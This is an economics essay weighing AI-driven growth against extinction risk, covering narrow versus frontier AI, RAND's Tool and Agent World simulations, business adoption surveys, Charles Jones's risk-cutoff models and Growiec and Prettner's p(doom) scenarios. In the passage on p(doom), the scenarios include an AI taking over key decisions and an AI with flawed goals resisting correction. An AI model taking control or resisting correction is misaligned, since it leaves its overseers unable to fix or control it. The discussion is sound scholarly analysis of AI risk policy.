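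AI could be dangerous without bringing fast growth. Jones argues in an essay with the same title as his May slides that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm. Large gains require machines that can do nearly everything, but someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long warned of extinction from AI. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), his main forecast is that the economy will grow at an ordinary 5% a year until everyone dies within seconds. The economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues don't share his prediction of doom, but they also expect modest growth, even if AI surpasses people at most tasks. If they are right about growth, delaying AI by a year would reduce later consumption by only about 1.5%, even though the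 delayed systems might be powerful enough to be very dangerous.

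## Whether narrow and existing AI would supply most of the growth anyway

Existing and narrow AI would stay in use during a frontier slowdown, so the economy would keep gaining from them. The cost of the slowdown is therefore the difference in growth between that future and one in which frontier systems arrive on time, rather than the difference between having AI and having none.

Suppose annual growth would be 2% without AI, 3% with existing and narrow AI, and 10% with frontier AI, and that a slowdown delays frontier AI by five years. If consumption starts at 1 and growth compounds continuously, consumption after five years is 1.105 without any AI, 1.162 with the slowdown and 1.649 with no slowdown. AI therefore adds 0.057 with the slowdown and 0.544 with no slowdown, so about 10% of the gain remains under the slowdown. If frontier AI would raise growth only to 3.5%, 66% of the gain would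 remain.

| Growth with frontier AI | Share of AI's gain kept after 5 years | Share kept after 40 years | Lasting loss of consumption | Loss if narrow AI added nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 69% | 30% | 33% |
| 3.5% | 66% | 95% | 2.5% | 7% |

Frontier growth begins after year five, so the share kept rises from then on, but the percentage loss in consumption stays the same. Narrow AI greatly reduces the loss only when the frontier forecast is modest. With a forecast of 3.5%, it cuts the loss by almost two-thirds, but with a forecast of 10%, the loss is nearly as big as it would be without narrow AI. People who say that narrow AI would supply most of the benefits are therefore also predicting that frontier AI would not add much more.

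### Tool AI and RAND's two worlds

The physicist Max Tegmark wants developers to build "Tool AI", controllable systems that he says could bring transformative advances in health care, climate and development without the existential risks of unbounded general AI. The independent researcher Gwern argued in 2019 that agents, which act on their own, inherently outperform tools at many tasks and are more economically efficient. If Gwern is right, a tools-only rule would sacrifice some performance across much of the economy and give every firm a reason to get around it.

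A tool in this sense need not be narrow. A general chatbot that only answers questions covers many subjects but leaves every action to its user. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a RAND study, treats tools as narrow. In its "Tool World", AI consists of specialized systems that assist people. In its "Agent World", general systems do any job at least as well as people and can copy themselves.

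Sytsma uses the same production function for both:

Y = K^0.35 × [A × (H + ωN)]^0.65

Y is output, K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of workers each agent can replace. In Tool World, N is zero, and AI helps only by making researchers more productive. A researcher with AI tools does the work of 1.1 to 1.9 researchers without them. In Agent World, firms turn computing hardware into agents. Each agent replaces 1 to 10 workers in production, or 1 to 20 researchers. Hardware gets 15% cheaper every year until it costs a hundredth of its 2025 price, and starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents can grow faster than the stock of hardware. In both worlds, new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

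Many of these numbers are guesses, so Sytsma ran a Monte Carlo simulation of the years 2025 to 2045, drawing new values from the plausible ranges for each of 1,000 runs. Growth averaged 1.8% a year with no AI, 2.0% in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World. By 2045 Agent World's GDP was on average 3.55 times Tool World's, but a minority of runs with explosive growth pulled that average up. The median growth rate in Agent World was 4.6%. After twenty years at that rate, an economy would be only about 1.65 times as large as one that grew at 2.0%.

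On the average figures, Tool World is 3% richer in 2045 than an economy without AI, and Agent World is 268% richer, so tools would supply about 1% of the gain. This counts strongly against the idea that narrow AI is enough, but it follows largely from how Sytsma defined the two worlds. AI in Tool World speeds up only researchers, so software that let an accountant handle twice as many clients would add nothing to output. For Agent World, he assumes that safety problems are solved, workers move to new jobs without friction, and agents are perfect substitutes for people. Sytsma calls Agent World's faster growth unsurprising, because he tied Tool World's growth to that of the human population. He presents the two worlds as extremes, with reality somewhere between them.

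The results depend most on how many agents a unit of computing power can run. Sytsma's range for this number spans a factor of a thousand, and he calls it "highly speculative". In about 2% of the runs, agents were so few and inefficient that Tool World grew slightly faster.

Sytsma also estimates how much safety would have to be worth to justify staying in Tool World until 2045. With an 8% discount rate, the required value ranges from 1.2 years of 2025 output for a planner with a γ of 10 to 2.8 years for one with a γ of 0.5. He considers this a low threshold if the alternative includes a risk of extinction. If the growth gap persists after 2045, the range rises to 2.4 to 7.7 years of output.

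He estimates that if agents could start to replicate one year earlier, the gain would be worth 60% of a year's output in the median run, so each month of delay loses about 5% of a year's output. Because 24 months at 5% come to 1.2 years of output, he suggests that safety measures which cause longer delays would exceed the threshold. The comparison doesn't work, because a two-year delay can't lose as much output as going without agents for the whole twenty years. The threshold is as low as 1.2 because a very cautious planner gives most weight to the runs in which agents add little, whereas the 5% comes from the median run.

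The 60% figure also overstates what AI adds. Sytsma gets it by moving the whole economy a year ahead along its path, which brings forward ordinary growth as well. By the same method, an economy that grew at 2% without AI would gain about 20% of a year's output. Roughly a third of his estimate is therefore growth that an AI slowdown would not affect.

### Unused value in existing systems

American businesses could still adopt much more of the AI they can already buy. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of employers whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the survey results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. At that pace, about 8 percentage points a year, two-thirds of firms would use AI by the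 end of a five-year slowdown.

The Census Bureau has changed the wording of its question twice. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that before November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which gave much lower figures. In October 2026 an executive order led it to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The second change seems to have made little difference so far, since the share on November 1 was 25.0%.

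A count of firms understates how many people AI reaches, because large firms use it more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when weighted by employment. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a November 2025 survey in which 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026. But paying for AI is weak evidence of using it, so the Census figure is a better guide to how many firms use AI.

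Most of this use is shallow. Among the firms in the Census working paper that had adopted AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions and 66% used it only to assist with tasks that people still did. About half of AI-using businesses appeared not to use it for any of the tasks the Census Bureau specified (Tran, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, 2026). Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training program for small businesses and found that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

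Executives also see little effect on output so far. For a National Bureau of Economic Research study, researchers surveyed senior managers at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to the Japanese outlet @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and the average gain in sales per employee was 0.29%. That gain is far smaller than the 9- to 12-fold speed-ups that Anthropic measured on single tasks. A faster task adds little to a firm's sales if the firm does not change the work around it.

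The same managers expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% between 2026 and 2028, and the Americans among them expected 2.3%. The American figure is about 0.8 points a year, close to the one point that the example above assumes for existing and narrow AI. But the managers presumably expected models to improve over that period. They also aren't expert forecasters. On average they used AI for an hour and a half a week, and 28% never used it.

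These surveys could mean either that existing AI has great value that firms have been slow to exploit, or that it has little to offer most of them. Garcia Luna (2026), in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, found that most businesses without AI say it does not apply to their operations. If they are right, they would need more capable systems to benefit much, even after five more years with today's models.

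However, slow adoption reduces the growth lost to a frontier slowdown under both explanations. A firm that needs years to reorganize around a new system would gain little from it in the first year. The exception is AI that requires no reorganization. A system that can take over a whole job, as a new employee would, could spread much faster than software that workers must learn to use. AI companies could also use automated researchers in their own laboratories without waiting for other firms to change.

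### Science and medicine

Specialized systems have produced some of AI's most impressive scientific results. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins in hours, a task that used to take months. Drugs designed with AI are in clinical trials, and materials scientists use machine learning to search through more designs than they could test. A slowdown that exempted narrow AI would let this work continue.

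These successes haven't yet made science as a whole more productive. AI Frontiers found no clear rise in American patents per researcher and no drop in drug approval times. AI reads medical images more accurately than most radiologists, but a hospital that wants to use it must deal with medical device rules, malpractice liability, insurance codes and state credentialing boards. The OECD's economists cite this kind of friction to explain their low growth forecast.

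A drug invented by frontier AI would also need trials and approval. If those are the slow steps, narrow AI already provides most of the speed that medicine can use, and patients would lose little if frontier AI were delayed. They would lose more if general systems could also do the parts of drug development that AlphaFold does not, such as choosing disease targets, designing trials and finding out why a promising compound failed.

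### The last tasks

The strongest reason to think that relying on narrow AI would mean losing most of the growth comes from models of full automation, in which an economy can grow just by building more machines. Growiec and Prettner explain that such growth is possible only once machines can replace people easily enough. Until then, extra machines bring diminishing returns because the number of brains per person is fixed, and long-run growth requires making people more productive.

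In Jones and Tonetti's weak-link formula, output rises 3.6-fold if machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks, and 7.2-fold if they do so at 99%. Going from 95% to 99% adds more output than the first 95% did. Narrow AI could therefore transform many occupations and still leave most of the possible gain unrealized, because output would be limited by the tasks that people still do.

Sytsma found a similar pattern in research. In the runs where agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, Agent World grew only marginally faster than Tool World. Where they made up 90% or more, it grew much faster by 2045, though his report is inconsistent about the difference, giving it as more than 15, more than 25 and more than 30 percentage points a year in different passages. Automating half of research brought only a small part of the benefit of automating nearly all of it.

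Tool AI has a serious problem as a way to have both growth and safety. Its advocates want people to supervise the machines and make the important decisions, but that human control is the bottleneck that would have to be removed for explosive growth.

Frontier AI may not remove the last bottlenecks to growth either, if customers insist on human teachers and nurses or the law requires a human signature. It could still add much more to growth than narrow AI in that case, but the loss from a delay would be temporary.

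### Whether narrow AI can advance without the frontier

In the example so far, narrow AI has its own growth rate, independent of progress in frontier models. This may be too generous, because developers often build specialized products by adapting general models, and these products improve when the underlying models do. Freezing frontier development might therefore slow narrow AI too, after a lag.

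Direct evidence on this is scarce. The Census figures don't separate older kinds of AI from newer ones, because the Bureau's definition covers chatbots as well as machine learning and voice recognition, which have been in common use for a decade or more. Other surveys give a rough idea of how much business AI depends on large language models, the general systems behind chatbots. Allen reports that 78% of the American labor force works at firms that have adopted AI and 54% at firms that use language models. About three in ten workers at AI-using firms therefore work at firms that use only other kinds of AI. In the four-country survey of managers, the most common use was text generation with language models, at 41% of firms, but about 30% used machine learning to process data.

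Small firms rely more heavily on general models. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reported that 86% of AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey used standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, while 12% had custom-built systems. The survey covers graduates of one business program, who may be unusually keen on new tools.

All of this depends on models that companies have already released, and a frontier slowdown would not withdraw them. Businesses could keep using today's chatbots, and developers could keep adapting today's models for law, accounting or chemistry. But they would lose the improvements that the next general model would have brought. AlphaFold, which learned from protein data for one purpose, shows that a narrow system can reach the top of its field without being built on a chatbot. Narrow AI would probably stagnate faster in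 some fields than in others, starting with software that works mainly in language.

Suppose instead that narrow AI adds one percentage point to growth at the start of the slowdown, but this contribution shrinks steadily to zero over the five years as developers exhaust what they can do with existing models. The share of the gain kept after five years then falls by half, from 10% to 5% if frontier growth would have been 10%, and from 66% to 33% if it would have been 3.5%. The lasting loss of consumption rises only from 30% to 31% in the first case, but doubles from 2.5% to 5% in the second.

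## Charles Jones's model and diminishing marginal utility

Suppose a slowdown would permanently lower consumption by 5% and cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the journal version of his 2023 working paper, Jones compares such changes by measuring both in utility, and works out how much risk would be worth accepting. He uses two small models. In the first, a planner maximizing expected utility chooses how long to run a dangerous AI. In the second, the planner must either adopt it permanently or never use it.

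### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the first model, consumption grows at rate g while the AI runs, and each year there is a chance δ that it kills everyone. If the planner runs it for T years, consumption per person rises from c0 to

c = c0 × e^(gT)

and the probability that humanity survives is

e^(−δT).

Jones simplifies the timing drastically. All the growth and all the danger arrive at the moment of the decision, and survivors then consume the same amount c every year forever. There are N people, and each gets u(c) units of utility a year. With pure time preference ρ, a constant flow of utility that lasts forever is worth 1/ρ times one year's utility, so the planner maximizes

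e^(−δT) × N × u(c) / ρ.

One more year of AI brings a chance δ of losing all future utility, an expected loss of δ × u(c) × N/ρ. It also raises consumption by a fraction g in every future year. An extra unit of consumption adds u′(c), the marginal utility, so the gain is g × c × u′(c) × N/ρ. The planner keeps the AI running while the gain is larger than the loss, and stops when they are equal. N/ρ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c), or

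v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

Here v(c) is the value of one year of life, measured in years of consumption at level c. Jones sets it at 6 for the average American today, because people's willingness to pay for safety implies a year of life is worth about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year.

Population size cancels because a larger population increases the number of people who would be enriched and the number who could die in the same proportion. The discount rate cancels only because everything in the model happens at once. Every future year therefore contains both the extra consumption and the lives at stake, so giving less weight to later years shrinks the gain and the loss equally.

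With growth of 10% and a hazard of 1%, another year of AI adds 10% to consumption but carries a 1% chance of losing the remaining years of life. Each year of life is initially worth six years of consumption, so this risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and the planner goes ahead. As people get richer, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, v, rises, and the planner stops when it reaches 10.

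If the hazard is 2% a year, the loss is equivalent to 12% of consumption from the start, and the planner never switches the AI on. The threshold is a hazard of 10/6 percent, or about 1.7%, a year. This threshold is the same for every γ, because γ affects how fast v rises but not its starting value of 6.

### Forty years or four and a half

Under CRRA utility, the value of a year of life is

v(c) = ū + ln c, if γ = 1

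v(c) = ū × c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1), if γ is any other number.

Setting today's consumption to 1 and today's v to 6 requires the constant ū to be 6 when γ is 1, 7 when γ is 2, and 6.5 when γ is 3.

With logarithmic utility, v rises from 6 to 10 when ln c reaches 4, so consumption must grow by a factor of e^4, or about 55. That takes forty years at 10% growth. If γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption is 11/7, or about 1.57, times today's level, which takes only four and a half years at the same growth rate.

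| γ | Years of AI at a 1% hazard | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Total extinction risk | Years of AI at a 2% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 54.6 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

Consumption has risen roughly 55-fold in the past 2,000 years, according to a summary of Jones's lecture at Markus' Academy, a Princeton series. Jones told SIEPR he was surprised that a planner with log utility would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone to get another rise of that size.

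The gamble looks less strange when measured in utility. Under log utility, forty years of AI raises each survivor's utility from 6 to 10 a year. A 67% chance of 10 is worth 6.7, about 12% more than a certain 6. If γ is 2, the same forty years raises survivors' utility to only 6.98, and a 67% chance of that is worth 4.7. In this case the planner does best by running the AI for four and a half years, which gives an expected utility of 6.08. Never building it would give 6, only 1.4% less.

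Jones's planner has an unusually strong reason to use AI, because the economy stops growing when the AI stops. Tom Houlden, in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, lets consumption keep growing at 2% a year without AI and spreads the danger over the years the AI runs. With these changes, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15 in the most affected case, and in another the planner no longer uses the AI at all.

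For log utility, Houlden's changes turn the stopping rule into

v(c) + g0/ρ = (g − g0)/δ,

where g0 is the growth rate without AI. AI now adds only 8 points to growth, and extinction would also destroy the ordinary growth still to come. With a 1% hazard and a ρ of 4%, the planner stops when v reaches 7.5, after fifteen years. If ρ is 1%, the stopping point is a v of 6, which is today's value, so the AI never runs. The discount rate no longer cancels. If γ is 2, the planner never runs the AI at any ρ between 1% and 4%. Houlden found that ordinary growth matters much less if AI brings growth of 30%.

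### Rich and poor gamblers

The value of a year of life rises with consumption, so rich and poor people should disagree about how long to run the same AI. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5. That person would run the AI for more than eleven years at a 1% hazard, and would still switch it on at 2%. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would refuse to run it even at 1%.

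Jones concludes that people in poor countries, and poor people in rich ones, have more reason to gamble, so his figures understate the risk that someone much poorer than the average American would accept by the same reasoning. He also told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Their wealth should make them more cautious in this model, but a γ close to 1 would more than offset this. An entrepreneur with log utility who consumes a hundred times the average has a v of 10.6, slightly too high for them to accept the 1% hazard. At fifty times the average, v is 9.9 and the entrepreneur would accept it. With a γ of 2, anyone who consumes more than 1.57 times the average would refuse.

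### A single risk of extinction

The second model replaces the annual hazard with a one-time probability of extinction from adopting AI. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year. With AI, it grows faster forever if humanity survives. Jones calculates the risk cutoff, the highest probability of extinction at which the planner should still adopt AI.

Growth now takes time, so the discount rate matters. Jones starts with pure time preference, adds the death rate and subtracts the birth rate to get an effective discount rate r. His baseline is 2%. For γ above 1 and starting consumption of 1, total discounted utility per person alive today is

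U(g) = ū/r − 1 / [(γ − 1) × (r + (γ − 1)g)].

The first term is the utility people would get if they lived at the maximum level from today onwards. The second is how far they fall short of that because their consumption is finite. Faster growth can shrink the shortfall but can't raise the first term.

If γ is 2, the first term is 7/0.02, or 350. At 2% growth, the shortfall is 1/0.04, or 25, which leaves 325. At 10% growth, the shortfall is 1/0.12, or 8.3, which leaves 341.7. The planner adopts the AI if the chance of survival multiplied by 341.7 exceeds 325, so the cutoff risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

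Jones also considers a singularity that delivers infinite consumption on the first day. This removes the whole shortfall and raises total utility to 350, but the cutoff rises only to 7.1% because 10% growth had already brought two-thirds of the possible gain.

The next table gives the cutoffs for four growth rates. The rows for 10% and infinite consumption are Jones's results. The other two come from applying his formula to 3.5% growth, the economists' median forecast for rapid AI progress, and to 30% growth, which is at the high end of the forecasts.

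| Growth with AI | Cutoff if γ is 1.01 | Cutoff if γ is 2 | Cutoff if γ is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 9.5% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 30% | 63.3% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

When utility is nearly logarithmic (γ close to 1), the acceptable risk of extinction depends heavily on the growth forecast. If γ is 3, even infinite consumption is not worth a 3% risk. Much of the dispute between economists who expect 10% growth and those who expect 30% therefore has little bearing on whether to take the risk, unless γ is close to 1. Jones told SIEPR that 10% growth "would be just as good as a singularity". That is a fair approximation if γ is 2 or 3, but it is badly wrong if γ is 1.01, because the highest acceptable risk is then more than twice as high for a singularity as for 10% growth.

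If γ is 1 or lower, infinite consumption brings infinite utility, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1. His reaction is a reason to distrust log utility at extreme levels of consumption, but we need evidence from people's choices to tell how quickly marginal utility falls over the range they have experienced.

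In his slides for a July 2025 talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones calls this choice "the Oppenheimer question". He explains the low cutoffs by saying that people don't need a fourth flat-screen television and would rather have more years to enjoy what they already own. The slides give a cutoff of "2% or less" for a γ of 2 or 3. That is right for 3, but his published figure for 2 is more than twice that.

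### Why infinite consumption is worth so little

For infinite consumption, the cutoff has a simple formula. It holds for γ above 1 and assumes that AI leaves death rates unchanged:

cutoff = [1 / (1 + (γ − 1)v)] × [1 / (1 + (γ − 1)g0/r)].

The first bracket is the share of the maximum possible utility that people don't yet have. If γ is 2, the average American gets 6 out of a possible 7 units a year, so the missing share is one-seventh. If γ is 3, the maximum falls to 6.5 and the missing share falls to one-thirteenth.

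The second bracket is the share of that gap that would remain without AI, after allowing for ordinary growth and discounting. With ordinary growth of 2% and an r of 2%, it is one-half if γ is 2 and one-third if γ is 3. Multiplying the brackets gives 1/14 (7.1%) and 1/39 (2.6%), respectively.

A higher γ lowers both brackets, because people are already closer to the maximum and ordinary growth covers most of the remaining distance sooner. A higher v lowers the first bracket, since people who value their lives more have more to lose. Faster ordinary growth lowers the second bracket. A higher discount rate raises it by giving less weight to the later years, when an economy without AI would have caught up.

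Ordinary growth includes whatever narrow AI would contribute. If existing and narrow systems raised ordinary growth from 2% to 3%, utility without frontier AI would rise from 325 to 330 when γ is 2, and the cutoff for frontier AI with 10% growth would fall from 4.9% to 3.4%. Narrow AI can weaken the case for a gamble without replacing most of the growth from frontier AI, because the first few points of growth add much more utility than later ones.

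### What Jones leaves out

With log utility, the planner in the first model chooses forty years of AI if Jones's made-up hazard is 1%, and none if it is 2%. Jones can calculate the second model's cutoff without assuming a level of risk, but anyone who uses the cutoff to make a decision still has to estimate the actual risk and compare the two.

Neither model includes research that makes AI safer. Jones acknowledges that the best policy may be to wait until the risk cannot be reduced any further, and only then to apply calculations like his. He added spending on safety in the 2025 paper that accompanies his slides.

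The cutoffs leave out safety research, so they are easy to misuse in an argument about delay. A risk below the cutoff is an argument against a permanent ban but not against a delay. Suppose γ is 2, AI would bring 10% growth, and the risk of extinction is 3%. The risk is below the cutoff of 4.9%, so adopting AI now is better than never adopting it, with an expected utility of 331.4 against 325. But if a two-year delay cut the risk to 2%, expected utility would be 333.8, so waiting would be better still.

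Jones also treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because his planner adds up individual utilities and each person faces the same 10% chance of dying in both cases. Many people consider extinction much worse because it would also prevent future generations from being born, whereas a population that lost a tenth of its members could recover. Jones says treating the two differently could lead to more conservative cutoffs.

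The second model also makes the generous assumption that 10% growth starts as soon as the planner takes the risk. The weak links that Jones has since stressed could delay that growth without delaying the danger. If the risk came immediately but growth stayed at 2% for another twenty years before jumping to 10%, the cutoff would fall from 4.9% to 2.3% for a γ of 2, and from 36% to 28% with log utility.

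Jones told SIEPR that his results were neither predictive nor prescriptive. His first model is most useful for showing how the reasons to accept or refuse the gamble relate to each other, because its numbers depend on an invented level of risk and an economy that cannot grow without AI. His second model gives a more informative range, but it still compares immediate adoption with a permanent ban.

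### Goods that do not exist yet

Jones's low cutoffs for infinite consumption depend on a fixed upper limit to utility. If γ is 2, that limit is 7, which means that no one's year of life could ever be more than a sixth better than the average American's today, however advanced the technology. Even Cowen's modest guess, that technology could make life about twice as good, is far above this limit.

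In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, a talk on what he called preliminary work, the economist Philip Trammell argues that the upper limit on utility rises when people invent new kinds of goods. He imagines a medieval society whose only consumption good is the horse. Its economists would find that each additional horse adds less utility and conclude that utility has an upper limit. Yet a middle-class person today seems better off than someone with any number of horses and nothing else. If utility depended on the same single measure of consumption in both societies, today's consumption would have to be more than infinite by the horse society's standards.

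Some economists would answer that official statistics underestimate growth because they miss the value of new products. Trammell thinks correcting for this is not enough. The usual method is to estimate how much extra income would compensate someone for going without a new good. For a person who can buy only horses, there may be no income large enough. Trammell accepts that many products, such as a loaf of bread twice the usual size, just give people more of what they could already buy. The limit rises only when a new good does something that larger quantities of the old ones cannot.

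In his model, people spread their consumption c evenly over a range of goods L. As long as c is larger than L, utility is

u = L × [1 − (c/L)^(1−γ)] / (γ − 1).

If γ is 2 and L is 1, consumption of 10 gives a utility of 0.9, and infinite consumption gives 1. Doubling the range of goods while consumption stays at 10 raises utility to 1.6, well above the 1 that infinite consumption of the old goods would give. If consumption and the range of goods grow at the same rate, utility also grows at that rate, without limit. Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023) quotes Trammell's abstract, which claims that standard models "typically arbitrarily understate the welfare benefits of growth".

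Trammell has some indirect evidence from financial markets. Investors demand much higher returns on shares than on bonds, as if γ were high. But they also save for a future in which they expect to be richer, as if γ were low. New goods would explain both, because people would lose interest in buying more of today's products but still want money for tomorrow's. Trammell doesn't claim this is the true explanation. People might also save because they expect to develop expensive habits or want to keep up with richer neighbors.

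New goods could change Jones's results a great deal. With a γ of 2 and infinite consumption, the cutoff rises from 7.1% to 15.6% if the goods AI makes possible raise the maximum utility by 10%, from 7 to 7.7. If AI immediately made life twice as good as it is now, the cutoff would be 46%.

These increases assume that the new goods would never appear without AI. Human researchers also invent new kinds of goods, and extinction would prevent people from enjoying those too. If ordinary research would raise the maximum by the same 10% just as soon, the cutoff would be 6.5%, slightly lower than with no new goods. Trammell's objection is therefore strongest against a permanent ban on an AI that could invent things people never would, and weaker against a two-year delay, which would only postpone those inventions.

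## The value placed on being alive

New kinds of goods would change how much better life could become. A model that weighs growth against extinction also needs a value for how good life already is compared with being dead.

Economists can usually ignore the constant in a utility function, because adding the same amount to every option doesn't change which is best. A household deciding how much to save makes the same choice whether its utility is −1/c or 7 − 1/c. The constant matters when one of the outcomes is death, because it is added only to the outcomes in which people live. With a γ of 2 and no constant, utility is −1/c, which stays negative however rich people get. If death counts as zero, a planner with this function would prefer extinction to survival. The constant ū in Jones's function prevents this.

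Jones sets this value using the value of a statistical life (VSL). Suppose workers demand an extra $1,000 a year to do a job that adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying that year. Together, 10,000 such workers receive an extra $10 million, and one of them can be expected to die, so the VSL is $10 million. Jones reports that US government agencies use about that figure or more when they assess safety rules. He spreads the $10 million over the forty years that a 40-year-old might still live, which gives $250,000 per year of life. He uses this figure to value a year of life at six years of consumption.

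The 6 is a rough number. In his March 2025 paper, Jones replaces the $40,000 for average consumption with a newer figure of $56,000, which would lower the 6 to about 4.5 and raise his risk cutoff for 10% growth from 4.9% to 6.3% if γ is 2. Dividing the $10 million by forty also treats a year of life at 79 as worth as much today as one at 40. If people discount their later years at 3%, the $10 million implies about $430,000 a year, or nearly eleven years of consumption, and the cutoff falls to 2.9%. In the same paper he also varies the VSL from $5 million to $15 million. With consumption at $40,000, this range gives cutoffs from 8.4% down to 3.3%. These differences could affect a decision, but they are much smaller than the effect of raising γ from 1 to 3.

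### A planner who tolerates almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner reach far stricter limits in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which they revised in April 2026. They consider transformative AI, meaning machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. Their scenarios branch on four uncertain events:

- whether such AI arrives
- whether it takes over the main decisions
- whether its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start
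- whether an AI with good goals would resist correction if those goals later turned out to be flawed

Disaster follows a takeover if the AI's goals are bad from the start, or if they are good at first but can't be corrected. If each of the four has a probability of one-half, the first route has a probability of 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. Growiec and Prettner offer such numbers only as illustrations. They ask how much risk a planner should accept and don't try to estimate the real risk.

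Without a takeover, consumption in their model grows at 1.75% a year and AI poses no extinction risk. In the best scenario, "cornucopia", AI takes over, remains aligned with humanity and raises growth to between 5% and 40% a year. In the other scenarios, humanity dies out immediately, dies out at some later date, or faces an extinction risk that rises as consumption grows. Like Jones in his second model, they find the tolerable risk of immediate extinction by comparing total discounted utility without a takeover to that in cornucopia.

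With a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction if γ (which they write as θ) is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5, and 0.001% if it is 2. The middle result is misprinted as 0.0028% in one passage of their text. It appears in their table as the fraction 0.0028, and they use 0.28% in their discussion.

A later extinction is easier to accept because discounting shrinks the loss. If γ is 1, the planner would take 30% growth followed by certain extinction as long as extinction came at least 42 years after the takeover. If γ is 1.5, the delay would have to be at least 196 years. Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic and conclude that a planner would refuse to build transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe.

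If γ is 2, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of 6.3% for 30% growth, more than 5,000 times the 0.001% here. The differences in discounting and ordinary growth are too small to explain the gap.

### Where utility reaches zero

The gap comes from the value of being alive. Growiec and Prettner use the utility function

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

which equals zero when consumption is 1. They interpret this as the minimum people need to survive. They don't print a number for today's consumption, but a value of about 47,000 reproduces their results at all three levels of γ. It is presumably annual consumption per person in dollars. In that case utility reaches zero at one dollar a year, and the average person consumes 47,000 times the minimum for survival.

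With a γ of 2, the function becomes 1 − 1/C and a year of life is worth C − 1 years of consumption, which is about 47,000 years, or $2.2 billion. Someone with these preferences would give up more than four-fifths of a year's consumption to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of missing that year, while Jones's average American would pay about $25 to avoid the same risk. The planner refuses almost any gamble because people already have 99.998% of the utility that infinite consumption could give them.

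With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the same zero point makes a year of life worth 10.8 years of consumption, not far from Jones's 6. The choice of zero point therefore matters much less in this case.

The last column of the next table repeats the calculation with a year of life worth six years of consumption and every other assumption unchanged. Those figures do not come from Growiec and Prettner.

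| γ | Value of a life-year in their model, in years of consumption | Tolerated risk, as published | Tolerated risk if a life-year is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 432 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

The same change would let the planner with a γ of 1.5 accept certain extinction after 63 years instead of 196.

The choice of zero point can reverse the recommendation. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At a γ of 1.5, a planner who accepted either estimate would reject transformative AI under the published limit of 0.28% but prefer it to a permanent ban under the recalculated limit of 16%. The claim that AI must be almost completely safe before anyone builds it therefore depends on a value of life that no evidence on people's choices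 supports.

Jones's calibration has the opposite problem. It fits the average American, but it also determines the income at which life stops being worth living. Utility falls to zero at one-seventh of average US consumption (about $5,700 a year) if γ is 2, and at one-sixteenth ($2,500) if γ is 1.5. Jones puts American living standards at around fifty times those of the least developed countries, so his function implies that most people there would be better off dead, which they evidently don't believe.

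He mentions the economist Sherwin Rosen's point that a year of life should be worth at least the year's consumption, since people have to be alive to consume. With a γ of 2, the model values a year of life at less than that for anyone who consumes less than about $11,400 a year. Its conclusion that poor people should accept larger gambles therefore results partly from the consumption level at which utility happens to reach zero.

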